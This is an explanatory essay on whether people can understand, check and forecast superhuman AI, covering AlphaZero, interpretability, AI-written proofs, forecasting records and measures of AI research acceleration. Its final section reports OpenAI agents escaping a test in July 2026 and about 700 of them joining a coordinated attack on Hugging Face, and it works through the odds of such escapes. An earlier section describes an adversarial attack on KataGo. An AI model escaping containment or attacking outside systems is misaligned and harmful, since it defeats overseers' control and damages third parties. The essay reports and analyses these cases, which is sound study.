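The results suggest some safeguards. A country could require two votes on an irreversible question, held a year apart. It could limit the length and speed of AI messages during a campaign, or require the companies that run the AI systems to check the systems' claims. None of these would help much against the companies themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its makers can favor one side by deciding which positions it will argue for.

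Helping people is also hard to separate from persuading them. The Habermas Machine brought people closer partly by changing their minds, and the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield worked on both that project and the persuasion experiments. A mediator that moves people towards common ground is more benign than a campaigner who moves them towards a client's position, but participants who can't tell true claims from false ones may not be able to tell which they are talking to.

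### Who counts, and for how long

Every decision process also needs an initial list of the people whose wishes matter, because it can't ask people who should be on the list without first choosing whom to ask. Yudkowsky wanted to begin with all the humans alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. He also worried that if an AI extrapolated a baby's mind in isolation, it might never arrive at an adult human, because the idea that babies should grow into adults belongs mainly to their parents.

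People who haven't been born yet can't vote, though they might make up nearly everyone affected. Digital minds, by contrast, could have too many votes, since one that copied itself 9 billion times would outnumber humanity if every copy could vote. But if no digital minds could vote, humans could do as they liked with minds that might be just as capable of suffering. People would have to settle this before the copying started, because afterwards the copies might be able to outvote them.

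A process chosen to keep the future open can itself become locked in, even without a superintelligence to enforce it. For over two centuries, the American constitution has given every state two senators, and no state can lose its equal share without its own consent. Wyoming therefore has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people, and an ordinary amendment can't change this.

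MacAskill wants the institutions of a viatopia to be hard to overturn, but he also wants to keep as many futures open as possible. A society can have some of both by making some things harder to change than others. For instance, a constitution could let an ordinary majority repeal any policy but require a much larger one to abolish elections. Laws could also expire unless a new vote renews them, so a small group that wanted to keep a law would have to win support for it instead of just blocking its repeal. But expiry works badly for bans on dangerous acts. If a ban on some weapon lapses for a year because a parliament can't agree, someone may have time to build it.

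### How much foresight a process needs

People who choose a process still have to make predictions, even if they don't have to predict the outcome. A long reflection is worth having only if knowledge and discussion tend to improve people's values. Futarchy requires a measure of welfare that will still be meaningful when the bets are settled, and Yudkowsky's plan requires an AI that will do what its designers intended. All the proposals assume that whoever has the most power will obey the result, so a fair voting rule makes no difference if a superintelligence can ignore the vote.

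Some of these predictions are easier to make than a description of the aftermath, because people can check how well a process has corrected mistakes in the past. Appeals courts free some innocent people, and scientists who repeat experiments discover some false results. But these records come from a world in which humans were the most capable thinkers and usually had time to notice their errors. A process that has corrected human mistakes for centuries might fail against a mind that can out-argue everyone involved.

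Anyone who accepts the strong incomprehensibility claim can't even make these modest predictions, or say that a fair vote is more likely than a dictator's whim to lead to a good aftermath. They might still prefer the vote, because many people want a say in their own future whether or not it produces better results. That is a good reason to hold a vote before the transition, and it doesn't depend on any forecast, but it doesn't help voters decide which option to choose.

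## Can people understand and forecast what exceeds them?

Evidence can help show how far people can trust their judgement about a mind more capable than their own. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, but people have years of experience with machines that beat every human at chess or Go, and more recently with machines that prove theorems mathematicians had failed to prove. Some forecasts about AI are also old enough to check.

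The evidence concerns four different abilities. A driver with a navigation app can *check* that she has reached the right street even if she cannot *follow* why the app chose the route. She may be able to *predict* that it will send her along the motorway but not *forecast* what such apps will do to traffic in her town. Someone who is good at one of these may be bad at the others.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

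The chess program AlphaZero taught itself to play without seeing any human games and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Dommaraju Gukesh and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, v. To measure how strongly a position showed the concept, they multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the results, which mathematicians write as v·z. They then took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered, and looked for the simplest v for which

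v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(worse)

at every step. If a concept is more strongly present all the way along the preferred line, it may be part of the reason AlphaZero chose that line. They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

This produced many candidates, some trivial or useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept only the concepts that made it better at new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

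Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in several puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives these scores.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
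|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 52 (46%)** |

(The journal prints the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but the percentage beside it fits 7 of 16.)

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead, even though the detour looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster missed the idea but understood it after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and called it "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying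 it and two of four afterwards.

Other concepts were harder to teach, including one that involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant but call the study only a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, so the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves.

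The method also selected concepts that another learner could pick up, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even when the lessons worked, the grandmasters learned from unlabeled examples rather than a full explanation, and the researchers admit that their descriptions may miss part of the concepts. Still, the result counts against the goldfish analogy, because a goldfish wouldn't improve at chess by watching AlphaZero's games.

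### Reading what a network computes

Researchers can also look for familiar ideas inside a network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal numbers, although nobody had taught it any of them. Such overlap is likely in chess because every player has to protect a king. A superintelligence might share fewer ideas with people in a field that humans have never studied.

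Language models learn from human writing, so it is less surprising that they contain human concepts, but researchers have also found methods in them that nobody put there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by a team at Anthropic in March 2025, traced some of the steps inside one of the company's models. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. Few schools teach addition this way, but the method is easy to understand.

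The team also tested its interpretation. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model had represented the word "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the researchers changed something in the model and got the kind of result they expected. But they wrote that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model did. A superintelligence would probably be much larger, and it might have a reason to hide what it was doing.

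### Proofs that nobody can explain

People can sometimes check a result they can't follow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours and produced a 166-page proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof because OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. But they had trouble learning anything from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complained that the paper didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine.

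A proof can be certain and explain very little. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Suppose this is true for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and

n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²,

so it is also true for n + 1. Since it is true for n = 1, it is true for every n. A computer can check this argument instantly, but a reader may still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. Now arrange nine dots in a square. One dot sits in the corner, three more form an L around it, and five more form a larger L around those. Each odd number is the border that turns one square into the next. Both proofs are correct, but the picture is the one that helps a reader see why.

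A computer can check the 166 pages without a picture like this, and mathematicians may take years to find one. There may be no such picture if the result is true only because thousands of separate cases happen to work out.

Lean also checks only what is written in Lean. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem didn't match the argument in the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs. Either way, readers who struggled through the paper were studying an argument the computer hadn't checked.

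OpenAI made the problem much larger on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of its best public service. If each manuscript took two weeks to read properly, one expert would need almost 28 years to read them all. Mathematicians can divide the work, but only a few people may know enough to judge a given paper.

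The first error was found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained an argument with a wrong sign and the other two depended on that argument. It revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

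Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

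The papers in OpenAI's release were hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Others found the papers better than they expected. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, noticed that the ones he read gave more credit to earlier authors. Mathematicians thought that understanding all the material could take months or years.

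Bad writing explains some of this difficulty, and people can fix it. Axiom's AI system produces Lean proofs, and human mathematicians then add an explanation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that some of this work has passed peer review. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI claims that other researchers have already built on its AI's disproof, published in May, of a conjecture about distances between points.

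Mathematicians also had this problem before AI. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees couldn't certify the whole proof, so Hales set out to have a computer check it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* retells this history and covers a lecture by Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, three days after OpenAI's release. Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to wider ends, and that focusing only on solving them now harms mathematics.

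Mathematics is unusually well suited to checking because mathematicians have agreed on exact rules for what counts as a proof, and a computer can apply them. Nobody has written such rules for judging a new constitution or a plan to protect the world from biological weapons. People could check some parts of a superintelligence's plan, such as the arithmetic in a budget, but they might have to carry out the rest to find out whether it worked.

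To check an AI's proof, mathematicians need to be able to see it as well as understand it. In late October OpenAI said that its model had settled part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Other mathematicians can't check the proof until OpenAI publishes it.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

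In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues showed that it can be badly wrong to predict that KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, will beat every amateur. A spectator could reasonably make that prediction, for the same reason they would expect a beginner to almost certainly lose to Deep Blue.

Researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, by having it play many games against the Go program KataGo and rewarding it for winning. It came to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat it. The adversary had learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

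Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Once he knew about the weakness, he could predict a superhuman player's mistakes well enough to plan for them.

The weakness was difficult to remove. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including some of the original team, tested this defence. They also tried repeatedly training KataGo against new adversaries and building a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the attacks the researchers already knew about, but none stopped a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

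The result might reassure someone hoping to control a superintelligence, since it shows that even a superhuman player can have weaknesses that people can understand and exploit. But it should worry people who depend on a superintelligence, which could be brilliant for years and then fail at something that looks easy. A chess or Go rating measures how a player does against ordinary opponents, and is a poor guide to how it would do against one who has spent a long time looking for a particular flaw.

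The researchers also had advantages that people might not have with a superintelligence. They could run KataGo as often as they liked without it learning from its defeats. It couldn't suspect it was in an experiment or change its goal. A superintelligence might do all three, and might look for its own blind spots before anyone else found them.

Current AI models are harder to predict than KataGo in one respect, because nobody can list everything they might do. A record of failures would help, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its mathematical model couldn't solve. Researchers can also read the reasoning that models write out as they work through a problem, but it has become a less reliable guide to what the models will do.

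### Forecasts that people have scored

Predicting one machine is much easier than forecasting a society that contains millions of them. For a 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. Most of the experts did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

Few people have scored forecasts over longer periods, because somebody has to write them down and then wait. In a study published in 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers had chosen questions about things that usually change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders.

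The difference makes sense. A country needs years to build a nuclear weapon, and specialists can watch for reactors and missing uranium. Borders can change within months, as they did when the Soviet Union broke up. People forecasting what happens after superintelligence may likewise do better on questions about large physical projects, such as how much energy a civilisation can collect, than on questions about who will be in charge. But unlike the nuclear specialists, who had several earlier cases to learn from, they would have none.

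Forecasts about AI itself have missed in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, about the future of AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in 12. But both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the same tournament, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

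*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred the other way. It described AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. When Kokotajlo's team graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measured progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, though many of the descriptions of what AI would be like had held up. The team was grading its own work, however, and it is easier to grade vague descriptions generously than numbers.

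Neither case is a reason to give up on forecasting. A planner who had combined the two groups' expectations would have had a wide range of dates and prepared for both early and late surprises. But these forecasts covered only a few years and mostly concerned what AI systems could do. Their scores are almost no evidence of whether anyone can forecast how people will live after the transition.

### Vinge's symptoms

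Vinge's forecasts are older and have had more time to fail. In 1993 he listed several symptoms people should see as the singularity approached, and he added others in his 1998 replies to critics. Most are vague, so the verdicts in this table are rough.

| Symptom | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines take over higher- and higher-level work | Yes, in some fields. AI produces research mathematics, though people still check and explain it |
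| Ideas spread faster, and even radical ones soon become commonplace | Plausible, but there is no agreed way to measure it |
| Other creative workers run into the science-fiction writers' wall | Partly. Anyone can now generate spectacular pictures, which comic-book writers had worried about |
| Programmers use biological methods to build very large systems | Largely yes |
| Technology causes lasting unemployment, beyond moving people to new kinds of work | Not on a large scale |
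| The best research organisations no longer run short of talented people | No. In 2025 AI companies reportedly offered some researchers over $100 million |

Vinge's most impressive forecast was about programming. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet against the singularity if engineers kept designing software in the usual step-by-step way. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that within 10 or 15 years people might describe the most powerful systems in terms borrowed from animals. Engineers now train neural networks instead of writing out their rules. These networks, which take their name from the brain, began to dominate image recognition in 2012, and the Anthropic team called its study of one a "biology".

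Vinge was less successful at forecasting how well people and machines would work together. In 1993 he suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, hoping they would play better than either could alone. Kasparov played such a match in 1998, and for some years the best teams beat the best programs. The programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If this happens in other kinds of work, amplifying human intelligence may keep people involved for only part of the transition.

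A symptom supports a forecast only if it would be less likely without the predicted event. Suppose there is a 90% chance that machines would take over higher-level work if the singularity were coming, and a 60% chance that they would do so anyway. Someone who thought the singularity was as likely as not should then raise its probability from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a correct prediction may be only modest evidence. Machines had been taking over skilled work since long before 1993, so a sceptic could have predicted more of the same. A sceptic would find it much harder to explain the two symptoms that haven't appeared, lasting unemployment and an end to shortages of researchers.

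The missing symptoms may be late ones. A company that still needs human researchers will go on competing for them, and may pay more than ever just before it stops needing them. Vinge didn't say in what order the symptoms should appear, so their absence so far is only weak evidence against him. His dates will be easier to judge, because the window he set in 1993 closes in 2030.

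## How gradual is the change so far?

Even if Vinge's forecast comes true on schedule, people could have anywhere from hours to decades to react. That depends largely on feedback, the extent to which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. Researchers argued about this for decades with hardly any data. By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the work at AI companies for people to start measuring the feedback.

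### Three futures from one equation

Let I stand for the capability of the best AI systems, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = cIᵃ.

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. On the right, c sets the general pace, and the exponent a is the strength of the feedback. The table covers three values of a, each starting from I = 1 with c = 0.1 a year.

| Year | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
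|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

When a = 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. When a is above 1, the percentage keeps rising and capability becomes infinite on a definite date, which is hyperbolic growth. No real machine can have infinite capability, so the equation must stop being true before year 10, but the world may have changed a great deal by then. When a is below 1, capability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

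After one year, the three futures differ by less than 1%. Tests of AI are much too rough to detect a difference that small, so people in year 1 couldn't tell which future they were in.

The exponent also makes precise Hanson's 1998 objection that people make the easiest improvements first. In his example of a machine that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter, a is 2 if every improvement is equally hard. If each improvement is 1% harder than the last, a is 1. If each is 2% harder, a is about 0, and the machine adds the same amount of intelligence every week. A very small difference in how quickly improvements get harder can therefore determine whether intelligence explodes or grows steadily.

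### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that believers in an intelligence explosion have never justified the growth they assume, which is often faster than exponential. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

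A period of very fast growth doesn't show that the growth will last. World population had been growing hyperbolically when a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 was a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. For every billion dollars they spent on research, adjusted for inflation, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and they made up for it with far more people and money.

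Believers in the singularity can use the chip example too. Chip makers kept up their pace by increasing their effort as fast as the work got harder. AI developers may find this easier, since copying an AI researcher takes seconds, while raising and training a human one takes decades. Thorstad replies that good ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, whoever is working on it. That is true, but effort could still grow faster than difficulty. He notes that many defenders of the singularity already build diminishing returns into their models, so their disagreement with him is about the size of *a*.

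Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, however clever the people or machines that design them.

Thorstad's argument from performance is less convincing. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But in the chess rating formula, every 400-point difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A player whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds against a fixed opponent, and we can't tell from chess which scale measures intelligence.

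The defenders' own evidence is weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately better design, citing Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than the average person and helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy ideas were still available. He also gives his opponents a lot to prove, because the hypothesis he attacks involves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if a never rose above 1 for a long period, machines could eventually far exceed the best humans at nearly everything and determine the course of events.

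### Tests that ran out of hard questions

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. It times skilled people on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the estimated length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists these approximate values.

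| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the horizon doubled about every five months. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 it doubled twice in six months, but this apparent acceleration is uncertain because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The low end would mean progress had slowed to one doubling every eight months, and the high end that it had sped up to one every six weeks. The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its present tasks.

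Critics also doubt the measure for other reasons. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a worker who fails half the time isn't reliable, and that success at programming may not carry over to other work. When METR requires 80% success instead of 50%, the horizon is much shorter. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR uses only tasks a computer can mark, that few of them punish mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Flaws like these would make every model's horizon too long, but they wouldn't necessarily change how fast the horizon grows. They would also distort the trend if companies trained their models mainly on work that a computer can mark.

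The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't have the same ceiling, because it combines results from many tests. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, gave the best model 150 points in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. It estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both figures look like a fairly steady climb.

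A steady gain in points can still mean explosive growth, however. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that every five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every four months, or a sevenfold increase each year. Because this progress is linear in points but exponential in hours, anyone calculating the exponent a must first choose which measure to use.

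### How much of its own research AI does

A rising score doesn't show whether AI caused the rise, so AI companies have started to measure how much AI contributes to their research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also said that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which suggests that AI can take over a lot of work without making it go much faster.

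In its November update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

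OpenAI warned that some of this improvement may come from researchers learning which jobs to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers also said that people had supplied nearly all the central ideas for the company's latest models. The exceptions were in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, where one researcher credited OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, with key insights and another said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

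These success rates are far lower than METR's horizons would suggest. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of about two hours, whereas the best models in METR's tests do so on tasks of at least 16 hours. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. He estimates that benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

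Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the tests implied, so the 32-fold gap between the tests and real work has been widening. If real work simply lagged behind the tests, five doublings would close that gap, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months.

METR also tested whether agents can improve a system that people have already improved many times. It used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% gain. METR started six models from the contest's 78th record, set in March 2026, and let them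 spend up to $10,000 a run. Of the best two, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no improvement. Hanson and Thorstad would expect such small gains after so many earlier improvements, though companies have released stronger models since.

### A doubling that outsiders cannot check

The most detailed evidence of feedback came in November 2026, after METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the estimate draws on several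 models that Anthropic had trained but not released. Those recent models may explain much of the difference between this estimate and what Anthropic said in September.

METR was confident that the company's training runs had not grown fast enough to explain the change. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but called that number very uncertain. It also warned, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that the index uses tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that starts behind its rivals can speed up for a while by catching up. Naam thinks this explains a good part of Anthropic's acceleration. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

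Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace when METR varied its method, and was only 1.4 times that pace when METR included other developers' models.

Anthropic's own employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in May, partly because its own research showed how badly people judge such things. But the two figures could both be right. Suppose AI makes half of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the other half alone. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

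1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85,

which is very close to METR's estimate. If that is what happened, making the first half faster still could never raise the total above 2. Further acceleration would have to come from the half that AI hasn't touched, such as waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run.

METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information. Outsiders can't judge for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly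 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would make the risks worse by giving other companies a "roadmap" for going faster.

The equation's result depends heavily on these uncertain numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon is the right measure of capability, that it now doubles every four months, and that it grew eightfold while its growth rate rose by a factor of s. If feedback caused all of that rise, then 8^(a−1) = s, and capability in the equation becomes infinite in 1/ln(s) years.

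| Speed-up s | Exponent a | Years until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.16 | 3.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.31 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 1.51 | 0.9 |

METR's lowest and highest estimates, from the same data, give dates more than nine years apart. If money or catching up caused the whole acceleration, a could be 1 or less, and there would be no such date. The same kind of calculation, with far better data, produced the forecast of an infinite population by 2026.

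### Slower outside the companies

Change has been much slower in the rest of the economy. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years, or in about three and a half if adoption followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies. The count treats a firm that uses AI for one small job the same as a firm that has reorganised itself around AI.

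Firms that use AI heavily don't always produce much more with it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and they found no matching rise in downloads. Somebody still has to decide what a program should do, test it and persuade people to use it. Max More expected delays of this kind in 1998, as Narayanan and Kapoor did more recently.

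Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the average rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Suppose one company earns £90 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns £10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

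### Sudden events on a smooth curve

Gradual progress in AI can still have sudden consequences. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 joined a three-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's later investigation. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

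An event like this can happen without any jump in ability. Suppose breaking into a system takes 20 steps and an agent has to get every one right.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If models improved evenly from the first row to the last over two years, anyone counting only completed attacks would see almost none for a long time and then a great many.

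Large numbers of agents make the change more abrupt. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of a test, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%. If each agent's chance rises to 1 in 1,000, that figure rises to about 70%. An agent that gets out can then tell the others how it did so. The calculation treats the agents as independent, but the agents in the July attack were exchanging messages, so the real risk could be concentrated in a few very bad days.

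Companies also create jumps by deciding when to release their models. Anthropic had been using the models behind METR's estimate internally for weeks or months while the public used weaker ones. When a company releases such a model, its customers get several months of progress in a day.

### Fast and slow forecasts

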